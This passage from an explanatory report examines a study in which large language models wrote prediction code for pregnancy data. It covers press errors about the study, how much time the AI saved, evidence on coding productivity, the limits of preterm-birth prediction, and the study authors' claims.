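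Outlets described the pair's role differently. Digital Journal left them out. The European Animal Research Association described them as one of several teams using AI, probably because of the ambiguous sentence in the release. ScienceBlog opened with a joke that the two had entered a data challenge and "won, sort of". They didn't enter one, and the models that outperformed the top human team came from code that nobody had corrected.

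The European Animal Research Association also misattributed a quotation to Victor Tarca, a high school student who had just co-written a paper. The quotation, which ends the release, is about how researchers with little background in data science won't always need wide collaborations or hours of debugging. It is signed only "Tarca", and the release mentions two people of that name. TUN and ScienceBlog attribute it to Adi Tarca, the professor, which fits the release, where Adi is the last Tarca introduced before the quotation. Attributing it to Victor makes a professor's prediction about other people's work read like a student's first-hand testimony that beginners can now manage without help.

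### Errors about the data and the scores

Live Science did the most new reporting, but it made several technical mistakes. It defines accuracy as the share of predictions that are correct, which is a standard definition but not the one the study used. This definition doesn't make sense for the gestational age tasks, because an estimate of 20.3 weeks for a true age of 20 weeks is neither correct nor incorrect. It could be applied to preterm birth but would mislead, as with the early preterm model that was 91% accurate without identifying any cases.

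Live Science also credits the win on the placental task to o3-mini, the LLM with the highest overall score, but the winning error of 1.12 weeks came from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The sentence may still be true as written. According to the paper's score sheet, o3-mini-high earned the accuracy point on this task in both languages, which required an error within 0.1 week of the best. Its error was therefore about 1.22 weeks or less, just below the top human team's 1.24. At 1.22 weeks, its lead would be about three hours. Sarwal and colleagues tested only the best LLM-written model against the top team, so nobody knows whether o3-mini-high's lead is more than luck.

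A third mistake is Live Science's statement that the code predicted gestational age "at birth". On the blood task, the models estimated gestational age at the time of the blood draw, which could be months earlier.

Several errors concern where the data came from. The release's figure of about 1,200 pregnant women from nine studies applies only to the microbiome training data. ScienceBlog applies it to all the data sets in the study, and the European Animal Research Association says UCSF researchers collected vaginal, blood and placental samples from the same 1,200 women. The three challenges used separate groups of women, so no model in the study could combine the three kinds of sample, which might well have improved its predictions. Digital Journal gives data on every pregnancy in the United States over a period of time as an example of the data involved, but none of the challenges included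 such a data set.

As Sarwal and colleagues report, none of the successful LLMs leaked information from the test set into training. ScienceBlog suggests that this reflects the quality of what the LLMs had learned from. That is possible but questionable, because the prompts had already specified which samples were for training and which were for testing. The LLMs therefore did not have to make one of the decisions that people get wrong.

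### Faster discovery or a warning to analysts?

UCSF presented the study as good news for patients. Gadye writes that faster analysis could lead to more reliable diagnostic tests, and quotes Sirota saying that the speed-up "couldn't come sooner for patients who need help now". SciTechDaily, Digital Journal, TUN and the European Animal Research Association all presented it the same way. TUN went further than the others, suggesting that similar methods could help with cancer, heart disease and infectious diseases. The study has no data on these diseases, and Sarwal and colleagues caution that the same LLMs may do worse on other conditions and other types of data.

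Unlike the other coverage, the ZeroHedge article opens with the prospect of AI replacing millions of jobs and a warning that people who analyze complex medical data "might want to pay attention". After that it hardly mentions jobs and, like the other coverage, mostly discusses the results and how better models could help pregnant women. It ends with the question of whether AI will be free of errors in one, three or five years. The warning serves more to attract readers than to make an argument, and neither the article nor the paper offers evidence about employment.

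ScienceBlog and Live Science fall between these two framings. ScienceBlog concludes that AI won't replace bioinformaticians (specialists who analyze biological data with computers) but could help a capable non-specialist get started. Live Science asks how the role of human researchers will change and spends much of its second half on safeguards, where it brings in outside experts.

Both framings depend on the same finding, that an LLM can write in minutes code that would take a programmer hours or days. Doctors who have data but no programmer will welcome this more than programmers will. Gadye adds that AI is no replacement for human expertise, but Adi Tarca's quotation in the same release comes close to ZeroHedge's point, because if researchers with little background in data science can do without wide collaborations, many of the collaborators they no longer need will be data scientists.

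## How much time did AI save?

AI most clearly saved time in writing code. An LLM took two minutes or less to produce a program that would have taken a person hours or days. The news coverage mixed this comparison with others that are less informative about AI. The most striking of these, six months against nearly two years, compares two different jobs.

| Comparison | AI study | Human teams | Main problem |
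|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one program | A few seconds to 2 minutes | A few hours to a few days | The human time is an estimate |
| Running the placental models | A few hours | Dozens of hours | The difference comes from the statistical method |
| Building a competition entry | No equivalent | Up to 3 months | This was a deadline, and nobody logged the hours |
| Whole project | 6 months, from idea to submission | Nearly 2 years to compile and publish | The projects had different tasks and end points |

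### Writing and running the code

Sarwal and colleagues report that the successful LLMs typically returned a program within two minutes. The study did not time a programmer, so the estimate of how long one would take comes from Gadye. The exact figure doesn't matter much, because even a quick programmer who needed three hours would take 90 times as long as an LLM that took two minutes.

The two-minute figure excludes human work such as writing the prompt, installing software packages and checking the output. It also applies only to the LLMs that succeeded. About two-thirds of the programs failed, and in ordinary use someone would have to fix the code or ask again.

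The difference in running time has less to do with AI, because ridge regression, which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 chose for the placental task, needs little computation. A person who picked it would have waited the same few hours. The LLMs did choose this fast method without any hint in the prompt, which has some value.

Running time also limits how much fast coding can help. Suppose a programmer needs 16 hours to write a program that takes 3 hours to run, and so gets the answer after 19 hours. If an LLM writes the program in two minutes, the programmer gets the answer after just over 3 hours. Writing the code 480 times faster therefore makes the whole process only about six times faster.

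The three-month figure is the time the organizers allowed for entries. The microbiome challenge was in fact open for 73 days, and a team could have worked on it for all of that time or for just one weekend. Entrants also had more to do than the LLMs, because their microbiome data were more complicated and they had to package their models so the organizers could run them.

### Six months against nearly two years

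Gadye writes that the AI project took six months from inception to submission, whereas compiling and publishing the results of the microbiome challenge took nearly two years. Live Science reports that the same process took the original teams "years", but the teams had finished within the 73 days, and only the organizers needed longer.

The six months given for the AI project end when the researchers submitted their paper, but the two years given for the challenge run until a journal published one, so they include peer review and production, which can easily take half a year or more. The journal version of the AI study came out about seven months after the preprint, and Sirota told Live Science that the team "got lucky with the review process".

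The challenge's dates make the gap look even smaller. Entries closed on 16 September 2022, and Golob and colleagues had posted a preprint by 11 April 2023, less than seven months later, which is close to the AI project's six months. The journal published the final paper on 21 December 2023, 15 months after entries closed and about 17 months after they opened. The "nearly two years" figure is accurate only if it includes preparation before the launch.

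That preparation was a large part of the job. The organizers harmonized the data from nine studies, as Golob and colleagues describe, and built a test set that included 172 samples whose DNA a UCSF laboratory extracted and sequenced. They also wrote an example model for entrants to start from. After entries closed, they scored roughly 250 submissions, then scrambled one table of data at a time to find out which measurements the best models relied on.

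They also combined the entrants' models into joint predictions. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.74 for preterm birth and 0.91 for early preterm birth, compared with 0.69 and 0.87 for the best single entries scored the same way. So some of those extra months went into producing better predictions than any one team had managed.

Sarwal and colleagues started with the cleaned data, test sets and scoring measures from this work. They also reused the human teams' scores, which they needed for comparison with the LLMs. Sirota said the data were "in good shape" at the start. A group without such data could face months of work before an LLM writes its two-minute program, unless AI also speeds up the cleaning.

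A fair test of speed would have timed programmers doing the AI study's task by hand, with the same prepared data and instructions.

### How much of a project is coding?

Writing code seems to have taken up little of the AI study's time. The researchers asked for at most 64 programs in the main test and 24 in the repeat runs. At two minutes each, 88 programs would take just under three hours. Live Science reported that the researchers had results in about three months and a manuscript ready within six. Nearly all of that time must have gone on designing the test, preparing prompts, running and checking the programs, and writing the paper.

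Consider a research project that lasts 180 days, of which 3 go on coding. If AI reduced the coding time to zero, the project would take 177 days, a saving of 1.7%. More generally, if coding takes up a share p of the project and AI makes it s times faster, the share of total time saved is

p × (1 − 1/s)

With p = 3/180, making the coding 100 times faster saves 1.65% of the project's time, and making it 1,000 times faster saves 1.67%. At these speeds, the saving depends almost entirely on p. If coding and debugging fill 60 of the 180 days, making them 100 times faster saves 33%.

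In Gadye's release, Sirota calls building analysis pipelines "one of the biggest bottlenecks in data science". That is most likely to be true for a group like Sirota's, which often works with data other people have already collected. It is much less true of a study that recruits patients. Researchers who enroll women at 12 weeks of pregnancy must wait more than six months for most of them to give birth, however quickly the code gets written.

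### When the saving could be larger

The 3-day example assumes that a programmer is free to start at once. Many doctors and laboratory scientists have no programmer on their team and must find one. If a doctor waits 60 days for a specialist who then does 3 days of work, an LLM that could replace both the wait and the work would save 63 days out of 180, or 35%. Adi Tarca's prediction that researchers won't always need wide collaborations is about this kind of gain. It could be the biggest benefit, but the study didn't measure how long anyone waits for help. A doctor working alone also loses a colleague who might have spotted a mistake.

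Faster coding could also lead to better models instead of shorter projects. An analyst who needs a day to write each program may try two or three methods. With an LLM, the same analyst could try 20 and compare them on held-out training data. The placental result shows why trying more methods could be useful, since a simple method did at least as well as an elaborate one. But 20 placental models at 3 hours each would still need 60 hours of computing.

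Asking several LLMs may not produce much variety in models either. Sarwal and colleagues found that the programs from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made identical predictions on both the blood and the placental tasks, and the three best programs on each microbiome task also made identical predictions to one another. They warn that widespread use of LLMs could narrow the range of methods researchers try. An analyst who wants 20 different models would probably have to name 20 methods in the prompts.

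Avasthi (2026) goes further, arguing in a blog post that with AI tools, automated laboratories and agents that run analyses overnight, a researcher can get from a question to a result and on to the next question in days instead of months. The gain would then build up, because each answer would let the next round start sooner. This is most believable where the next question needs only existing data or an experiment that a machine can run. It is harder to see this working for questions about pregnancy that need new patients.

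### Does faster coding lead to more finished work?

The best evidence from 2026 is about software companies and app developers rather than biomedical research, but it shows what can happen to the later stages of a job when the first stage speeds up.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they become part of the product. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' more cautious estimate, which excludes the effects of company-wide changes, is that AI use raised output by 46%.

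The typical pull request got bigger, so the developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews filled much of the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. However, He and colleagues note that they did not measure how much the added code was worth.

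The gain also depended on the age of the code. Developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests in code collections started since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, which could be due to chance. The pregnancy tasks were closer to working in the newer collections, because the LLMs wrote short programs from scratch.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how AI tools affected both writing code and releasing software, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of code changes) by up to 180%, but the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of finished releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

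Their explanation is that people still have to review, test and release what AI writes, and that more code is a weak substitute for this work. They put the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. A simplified version of their model with equal weights shows what this means:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output to 1.21. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and output is 1.26, so in this example AI-written code can raise output by at most 26% unless the human stage also speeds up.

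Demirer and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply outside software. Medical research may well have tighter limits because it also depends on patients, laboratories and ethics committees. But those limits can shift, and Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports Demirer's advice to find where people spend too much time and use AI there too. In a hospital research group, that might mean cleaning data or drafting applications rather than writing models.

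Scientific papers are a closer comparison to the pregnancy study, and their number has risen quickly. arXiv is an online archive where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers that usually haven't been peer reviewed. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then again over the next two. At the earlier rate of growth, the 2026 figure would have been about 24,700. Boboris attributes the increase partly to AI making parts of research faster and easier.

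ArXiv's staff and volunteer moderators couldn't keep up with submissions. September's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, and on 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a "stopgap". The blogger telescoper (2026) noted that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large groups can take turns. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), October brought a record 42,152 submissions. October is a day longer than September, though, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%.

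AI has probably helped researchers finish more papers, a bigger effect than Demirer and colleagues found for software releases. But a count of papers, like a count of pull requests, doesn't measure how much anyone has learned. Avasthi objects that the cap makes the pace of published science depend on how much time moderators have. That's true, but their time was scarce before the cap, and a preterm birth model that an LLM writes in two minutes needs as much checking as one that took a programmer three days.

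## Does the study bring a test for preterm birth closer?

The study does not directly bring a test closer, because the LLM-written models for preterm birth are too weak to help a doctor and writing code is only one of several obstacles to a useful test. It could help indirectly if faster analysis lets researchers examine more possible warning signs, but nobody has shown this yet.

UCSF's February release raised the hope of better diagnosis, and SciTechDaily's summary added the hope of better care for vulnerable newborns. Eight months later, UCSF's *Why Autoantibodies May Be Linked to Preterm Birth Risk in Some Women* (2026) still reported that doctors struggle to predict which pregnancies are at highest risk.

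### What the scores would mean for 1,000 pregnancies

Suppose 1,000 pregnant women take a test based on one of the study's models. At the worldwide rate of 11%, 110 of them will deliver preterm and 890 at term. The test gives each woman a risk score, and her doctor flags any score above a cutoff. The cutoff is set so that 10% of the women who will deliver at term, or 89 women, get a false alarm.

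To estimate how many preterm births the test would catch, assume that the scores of both groups follow bell-shaped (normal) curves with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

distance = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For an AUROC of 0.57, the distance is 0.25. The cutoff lies 1.28 standard deviations above the term average, so it is 1.03 above the preterm average. About 15% of the preterm group score higher than that, or 17 of the 110 women.

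| Model | AUROC | Preterm births found, out of 110 | False alarms | Share of flagged women who deliver preterm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 11 | 89 | 11% |
| Best LLM | 0.57 | 17 | 89 | 16% |
| Top human team | 0.68 | 29 | 89 | 25% |
| A much better test (hypothetical) | 0.90 | 77 | 89 | 46% |

These numbers don't come from the paper. In this illustration, the best LLM-written model would find about six more preterm births per 1,000 pregnancies than picking women at random would, and it would miss 93. Even the gain of six is uncertain, because the model's AUROC could be due to chance.

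The bell curves are only a rough guide. Golob and colleagues give actual error rates for one of the two winning preterm models, which they retested without information on when the samples were taken. The model detected 42% of the preterm births and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the term births. In the group of 1,000, that would be 46 preterm births detected and 111 false alarms. The bell curves predict only 36 detections at that false-alarm rate, but the test set was small enough that chance could explain the difference.

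The human teams' results for early preterm birth are more promising. If 15 of the 1,000 women deliver before 32 weeks, a model with the organizers' top AUROC of 0.87 would identify about nine of them, while the best LLM-written model would identify two or three. But the better model would also wrongly flag about 98 others, so only about one in 12 flagged women would deliver that early. A flag might justify extra check-ups, but not a treatment with serious side effects.

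### Why better code isn't enough

The signal in the vaginal microbiome is weak and varies from woman to woman. Two people typically share fewer than half of their microbes at the finest level of genetic detail, according to Golob and colleagues. When they plotted the samples by their bacteria, the preterm and term samples didn't separate clearly, and the links between particular bacteria and preterm birth changed from one trimester to the next. They also cite an earlier model, developed with 12 vaginal microbiome data sets, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.28 (worse than guessing) to 0.79.

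Preterm birth is hard to predict partly because the term covers several different problems. Bacteria that spread upward from the vagina can infect the womb. Golob and colleagues suspect this happens more often in early preterm births, which would help explain why those were easier to predict. There is less reason to expect a vaginal swab to predict a delivery that doctors bring forward because of preeclampsia. The public training data often didn't record which kind of preterm birth a woman had, so the models treated them all alike.

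The training data were also inconsistent and incomplete. The software that converted the nine studies to a common format couldn't remove every difference between laboratories, and one study's estimates of bacterial diversity remained about ten times higher than expected. The data lacked ages for more than half of the 1,268 people and ethnicity for all but eight. These gaps make it hard to check whether a model works equally well for different groups of women.

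A clinical test would also need validation, which means testing a finished model on new patients. In an earlier UCSF article on the challenge, Tomiko Oskotsky argued that having several strong, independently developed models increased confidence that the vaginal microbiome could be useful in the clinic. Her point is fair, but the teams trained their models on the same data and the organizers tested them on the same 148 pregnancies, so agreement between the models can't show that they would work elsewhere.

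Golob and colleagues call the models "shovel ready" for clinical trials, but also say the models need prospective validation, in which researchers enroll women, take samples on a fixed schedule and wait to see who delivers early. They want this validation to include places with fewer resources.

### What could a doctor do with a warning?

Even an accurate test would be of limited use because there are few treatments. Sarwal and colleagues write that the only effective way to prevent preterm birth is vaginal progesterone, a hormone treatment, for women with a short cervix. Doctors find those women with an ultrasound scan, not a microbiome test.

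*Prognostic value of cervical length for spontaneous preterm birth in asymptomatic women* (Wang et al., 2026) pooled data on 91,404 women from 27 studies. The average cervix was 40 mm long at about 20 weeks. Women with a 20 mm cervix had 6.2 times the odds of a spontaneous preterm birth that women with a 40 mm cervix had, and women with a 30 mm cervix had 2.1 times the odds. If the risk at 40 mm is 4%, the risk is about 21% at 20 mm and 8% at 30 mm.

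But very short cervixes are rare. If lengths follow a bell curve with the study's standard deviation of 9 mm, only about 1.3% of women measure less than 20 mm. Spontaneous preterm births occurred in 5.2% of the women, so even if everyone below 20 mm delivered early, they would account for only a quarter of those births. A new test could be useful if it found women at high risk whose cervix looks normal, but doctors would then need a treatment that works for these women.

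A warning could have other benefits. Live Science mentions closer monitoring, and Golob and colleagues list two treatments that help the baby without preventing an early birth. Corticosteroids help the fetus mature, and magnesium sulfate given before 32 weeks reduces the risk of cerebral palsy. A woman who knows she is at risk could also plan to give birth at a hospital with a neonatal intensive care unit.

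Golob and colleagues point out that prediction could also make it easier to find new treatments. A trial that needed 100 preterm births to compare two treatments would have to enroll about 910 women at average risk, but only about 400 women flagged by the top human team's model. Researchers would have to test about 3,400 women to find those 400, so prediction would help most if the test were cheap and the treatment expensive.

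### How well do other prediction models work?

Much larger studies have also found pregnancy problems hard to predict. *Machine Learning–Based First-Trimester Antenatal Risk Prediction for Adverse Maternal and Neonatal Outcomes* (2026) used routine records from about 771,000 pregnancies in Sweden, Chile and Singapore. The researchers trained a separate model for each country to predict whether a pregnancy would have any of several bad outcomes, including preterm birth, low birth weight, stillbirth and severe bleeding. The models used only information available by 14 weeks, such as age, weight and medical history. In Sweden, more than half of the pregnancies with one of these outcomes involved a preterm birth.

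| Country | Pregnancies | Share with a bad outcome | AUROC of existing risk assessment | AUROC of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 727,354 | 10.4% | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Chile | 5,934 | 21.9% | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Singapore | 37,813 | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The Swedish model identified half of the bad outcomes at a cutoff that gave 30% of healthy pregnancies a false alarm. Per 1,000 pregnancies, that means identifying about 52 of 104 bad outcomes, with 269 false alarms.

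The models beat existing practice in all three countries, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors. If a doctor spots a high-risk pregnancy and prevents the bad outcome, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. The researchers acknowledge this and have started a randomized trial that compares AI-assisted risk assessment with standard care. They write that no AI model for assessing risk in pregnancy has yet been rigorously tested in such a trial.

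Their most relevant finding for the UCSF study is that the choice of method made little difference. The best scores from established methods and a newer AI model for tables of data were the same or nearly the same. They concluded that the algorithm mattered less than how much information the data contained about the outcome. An LLM could have written 100 more programs for the same data, but the predictions probably wouldn't have been much better.

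Researchers at MIT and the health care provider Kaiser Permanente reviewed more than 800 papers and came to a similar view of the field, according to *Could AI be used to predict pregnancy complications?* (McCormick, 2026). They found that many models needed specialized data or worked poorly on patients unlike those in their training data. Others identified an illness that a woman already had instead of forecasting a new one.

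The team then trained its own models for seven problems, including preterm birth, on routine data from more than 400,000 Kaiser pregnancies and tested them on All of Us, a smaller national data set. Cassandra Parent, the study's first author, said that predicting gestational diabetes, preeclampsia and gestational hypertension could make a difference to patients at a reasonable cost, and contrasted this with predicting birth outcomes.

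Ultrasound images may contain more information than routine records. Software called Delivery Date AI uses the images to predict how many days remain until birth. The *Perinatal artificial intelligence in ultrasound (PAIR) study* drew on 877,141 images from 5,714 women. The researchers trained the software on images from 4,505 of the women and tested it on images from the other 1,209. An independent monitor kept the test group's delivery dates hidden from the software.

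Contemporary OB/GYN (2026), which covered the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance of the software in March, reports that an early version had an R² (the share of variation in the outcome that the predictions account for) of 0.90 for term births but only 0.48 for spontaneous preterm births. The figure for term births is less impressive than it looks, because a program that only dated the pregnancy and counted forward to 40 weeks would also get a high R². Much of the variation comes from when the scan is done, since a woman scanned at 12 weeks has about 28 weeks to go and one scanned at 36 weeks has about four.

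For preterm births, a later version of the software was off by an average of 20 days. With that error, a woman who will deliver at 35 weeks could get a predicted date just short of 38 weeks, which counts as full term in the preterm birth tasks. The software is much closer to clinical use than the LLM-written models, but it is still inaccurate for preterm births.

### Could faster analysis turn up better markers?

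The best case for the study's medical value is that easier analysis would let researchers test more candidate markers, molecules or microbes that might signal a preterm birth. Sarwal and colleagues don't make this argument explicitly, but they write that reliable markers from omics data are scarce and that LLMs could increase research output.

March of Dimes' *PRC Doctors Create Preterm Birth Blood Test* describes how researchers conducted such a search for a recent blood test, narrowing 21 promising candidates to three. One of them, GPX3, is an enzyme that protects against inflammation and a form of chemical damage to cells. Ling, a doctor quoted in the article, hopes to identify high-risk women in the first trimester because low-dose aspirin and progesterone work best when started before 16 to 18 weeks. Ling is more optimistic about the available treatments than Sarwal and colleagues are.

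If LLMs let a laboratory analyze more samples in more ways, it might find markers it would otherwise have missed, but it would also find more false leads. With a p-value threshold of 0.05, about one in 21 useless markers will pass by luck, so a researcher who tests 2,000 of them will accept about 100. Researchers can use stricter thresholds, but they still need new patients to confirm whatever passes. Faster analysis would therefore increase the demand for validation, which is already in short supply. The review *The enemies of reliable and useful clinical prediction models* (2026) calls for "fewer but better models" and more resources for testing them and putting them to use.

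### The trouble with dubious data

Medicine already has a problem with prediction models that nobody should have built. In February 2026, Alexander Gibson and Adrian Barnett of the Queensland University of Technology posted a preprint that identified 124 papers with prediction models based on two public Kaggle data sets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. *Nature* covered the findings in April, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026).

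The data sets contained thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, which is unusual for real medical data. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) raised the count to 125 studies in the version of *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* published in June. They could not verify that either data set was authentic, and found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. QUT (2026) reports that the data sets met none of nine standard criteria for documenting where data come from.

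Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models were in clinical use, and a medical device patent cited another. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. By July, journals had retracted seven of the papers. One author had defended the data by listing 25 other articles that used them. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that such data sets are for benchmarking and development, not for medical decisions.

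The pregnancy study doesn't have this problem, because the challenge organizers documented where their data came from. These findings also don't show that AI-written code was to blame for the bad papers. But the LLMs in the pregnancy study were given a description of the data and a task, and a program written that way would run just as well on invented patient data. An LLM can easily write code to count duplicate records if asked, but code can't recover missing information about where the patients came from.

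## What did the authors say AI could change in health research?

The study's three senior authors each spoke to the press about what AI could change. Their predictions were bolder than those in the paper, which covers many of the same topics.

| Speaker | Claim to the press | Closest statement in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Marina Sirota, UCSF release | AI could relieve the bottleneck of building analysis pipelines | LLMs write code quickly when the prompt describes the data precisely, but will probably do worse on more complex models |
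| Marina Sirota, Live Science | AI can speed up cleaning and normalizing data too | LLMs can automate complex preparation steps, but researchers still need to test them on missing data |
| Adi Tarca, UCSF release | Researchers with little background in data science won't always need wide collaborations | LLMs let people who can't code produce a first version of an analysis |
| Tomiko Oskotsky, UCSF release | This kind of work is only possible with open data sharing | Competitions have widened access to data but bring problems with quality and reproducibility |

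### Building pipelines and cleaning data

An analysis pipeline is the sequence of code that loads and prepares data, fits a model and scores it. Sirota's claim about pipelines has the most support, since the four stronger LLMs wrote working ones in 21 of 32 attempts. But these were all simple pipelines that used a complete table with one row per sample and predicted either a number or a yes-or-no outcome. Sarwal and colleagues say that repeated observations of the same patient, missing data and outcomes with several categories still need testing. A hospital study of blood pressure in pregnancy could easily have all three, with five readings for one woman, two for another who missed appointments, and four possible diagnoses at the end.

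The study provides less evidence about data cleaning. The closest test was the blood task, where the programs had to retrieve and organize the data themselves. The four stronger LLMs succeeded in three of eight attempts, all three in R, compared with 18 of 24 on the other tasks. They could prepare the data when the manuals contained worked examples, which is useful but falls short of sorting out an unfamiliar hospital database.

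Normalizing means adjusting measurements so that results from different laboratories or machines are comparable. For the microbiome data, experts had already done much of this with a tool called MaLiAmPi. March of Dimes (2025), the US maternal and infant health charity whose research center at UCSF helped fund the study, calls the resulting data "AI-ready".

Writing the code for this step can be easier than deciding what it should do. Suppose laboratory A's readings for one bacterium are always 2 units too high, and 40% of its patients delivered preterm, compared with 10% at laboratory B. A model could then score well by identifying which laboratory handled a sample. Subtracting each laboratory's average from its readings prevents this. But if women who deliver preterm do carry more of the bacterium, the subtraction also removes part of that real difference. An LLM can write the code in seconds,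 but whether to subtract the averages depends on how the laboratories worked and who their patients were. The study didn't test whether LLMs can make that kind of decision.

Sarwal and colleagues also discuss uses of AI beyond writing code. They expect the most useful medical predictions to combine omics with routine clinical data, as RSClin does for early breast cancer by adding a 21-gene score to information about the tumor. They also point to NYUTron, a language model trained on health records, and RETFound, a model for images of the retina. Both learn directly from the notes or images, which the pregnancy study did not test. The study's only hint about clinical data is that adding it may not help. The top human model for the placenta used information about pregnancy complications, and the best LLM-written model did slightly better without it.

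### Collaboration and open data

Tarca's claim is modest, because "won't always" allows for many projects that do need a team. It is plausible for debugging, which Ma and Ji's students could often do by describing the problem to an LLM in plain language. But the pregnancy study is an awkward example of working without wide collaborations, because its 12 authors came from UCSF, Wayne State, New York University, the National Institutes of Health and a Michigan high school. The R expert who checked the LLMs' output was also experienced enough to have contributed software packages. Gadye cautions in the same release that scientists must watch for misleading results and step in when the AI fails, but a researcher who works alone with a limited background may not recognize a misleading result.

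Oskotsky's claim is true of this study, which took its data, test sets and human scores from open competitions. The pool of shared data has also grown. *Enabling precision medicine in neonatology*, which describes the preterm birth database that Sirota and Oskotsky now direct, counted 13 molecular studies in January 2018. By September 2025, the database had 79 studies with nearly 31,000 participants, according to March of Dimes. The National Science Foundation had picked the vaginal microbiome data as one of ten community data sets for a pilot program that gives US researchers shared resources for AI.

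The MIT and Kaiser Permanente team trained its models on the records of more than 400,000 pregnancies at a private health care provider, so "only possible" is too strong as a general rule. Open data let outsiders check a result or repeat the test when better LLMs come out, but they also make it more likely that an LLM was trained on the published solutions.

### Would LLMs make analysis more consistent?

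Sarwal and colleagues' main argument about method is that LLMs could make analysis more consistent by writing standardized code and preparing the data the same way each time. In an open competition, every team prepares the data and writes its code in its own way, so if one model beats another, the reason may be a better statistical method, different preparation or a bug. Sarwal and colleagues add that LLMs' answers vary too.

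o3-mini-high built models differently when it was given the same prompts again, which shows that a prompt is a poor record of an analysis. The program is a much better record, and Sarwal and colleagues published all the LLMs' programs and error messages, so anyone can rerun the code.

Human teams can also publish their code. DREAM Challenges says in its FAQ that it always publishes the methods of both winning and losing teams, and that at least two members of each scoring committee write the scoring code independently to catch mistakes. Competitions can follow good practices without LLMs, though LLMs might make this easier.

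Standardization also has a downside, which Sarwal and colleagues call convergence. If everyone uses similar LLMs, they may all end up with the same few methods, including poor ones.

The matching placental predictions from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 show how this can happen even between LLMs from rival companies. Their programs used different versions of ridge regression, but for any fixed penalty λ above zero, the method has exactly one best set of weights, so two programs that use the same λ on the same data will agree, however differently they are written. Most likely, both LLMs set the same λ, perhaps because it was a common default.

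Identical entries would leave a competition with ties, but the bigger loss would be in what organizers can learn and build from the entries. In the microbiome challenge, the best combination of models beat every single entry. Combining helps because different models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If n models have the same RMSE, their errors average zero, and every pair of models has errors with correlation ρ, the RMSE of their average prediction is

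combined RMSE = single RMSE × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If three models for the blood task each had an RMSE of 5.4 weeks and their errors were unrelated (ρ = 0), averaging their predictions would cut the RMSE to 3.1 weeks. With a more realistic correlation of 0.8, it would fall only to 5.0 weeks. If the models were identical (ρ = 1), it would stay at 5.4 weeks.

Organizers also learn from what successful models have in common. Most of the leading models for predicting early preterm birth relied on bacterial diversity, which was informative because different teams had chosen to use it. If every team had submitted the same LLM-written program, the organizers would have learned only what that program tended to rely on.

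It's hard to say how likely this is. Sarwal and colleagues gave every LLM the same prompt and never asked for an unusual method, whereas competing teams would write their own prompts and try to stand out. Human teams copy popular methods too, but they have usually had more than a handful of sources to copy from, so Sarwal and colleagues are right to treat the risk as real.

### Data leakage and feature selection

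Sarwal and colleagues also suggest that LLMs could help researchers avoid overstating how accurate their models are. They single out feature selection bias, a common form of data leakage. A feature is one measurement, such as the activity of one gene. Omics data contain so many features that researchers often keep only the most predictive ones. The bias arises when researchers choose those features using the whole data set and only then set some patients aside for testing.

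Suppose a researcher has blood samples from 100 women, half of whom delivered preterm, and 10,000 measurements that have nothing to do with preterm birth. Some will differ between the two groups by chance. The researcher uses data from all 100 women to pick the 20 measurements that differ most between the groups, then trains a model on 70 of the women and tests it on the other 30.

The test is unfair even though the model did not train on those 30 women, because the researcher chose the 20 measurements partly because they happened to separate those same women by outcome. A rough calculation gives a test AUROC of about 0.98 for a model that would do no better than guessing on new patients. If the researcher had split the women first and chosen the 20 measurements using only the other 70, the test AUROC would have averaged 0.5, the correct value.

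None of the four working LLMs made this mistake, but that is weak evidence because the prompts had already split the data. On the placental task, the winning ridge programs used every methylation site, so they had no selection step to get wrong.

The sample was also small. Even if 21 independent programs contained no leaks, the true leak rate could be as high as 13% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). But these programs weren't independent, since four LLMs wrote all of them and some made identical predictions. Counting each LLM as one observation raises the upper limit to 53%.

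In a harder test, researchers would give an LLM one table that hadn't been split into training and test sets, with several samples from some of the women, and ask for a model and an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. The LLM would have to split the data before choosing features and keep all of each woman's samples in the same set. Analysts face those decisions in ordinary research, and the study doesn't show how often LLMs get them right.

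### Privacy, cost and local models

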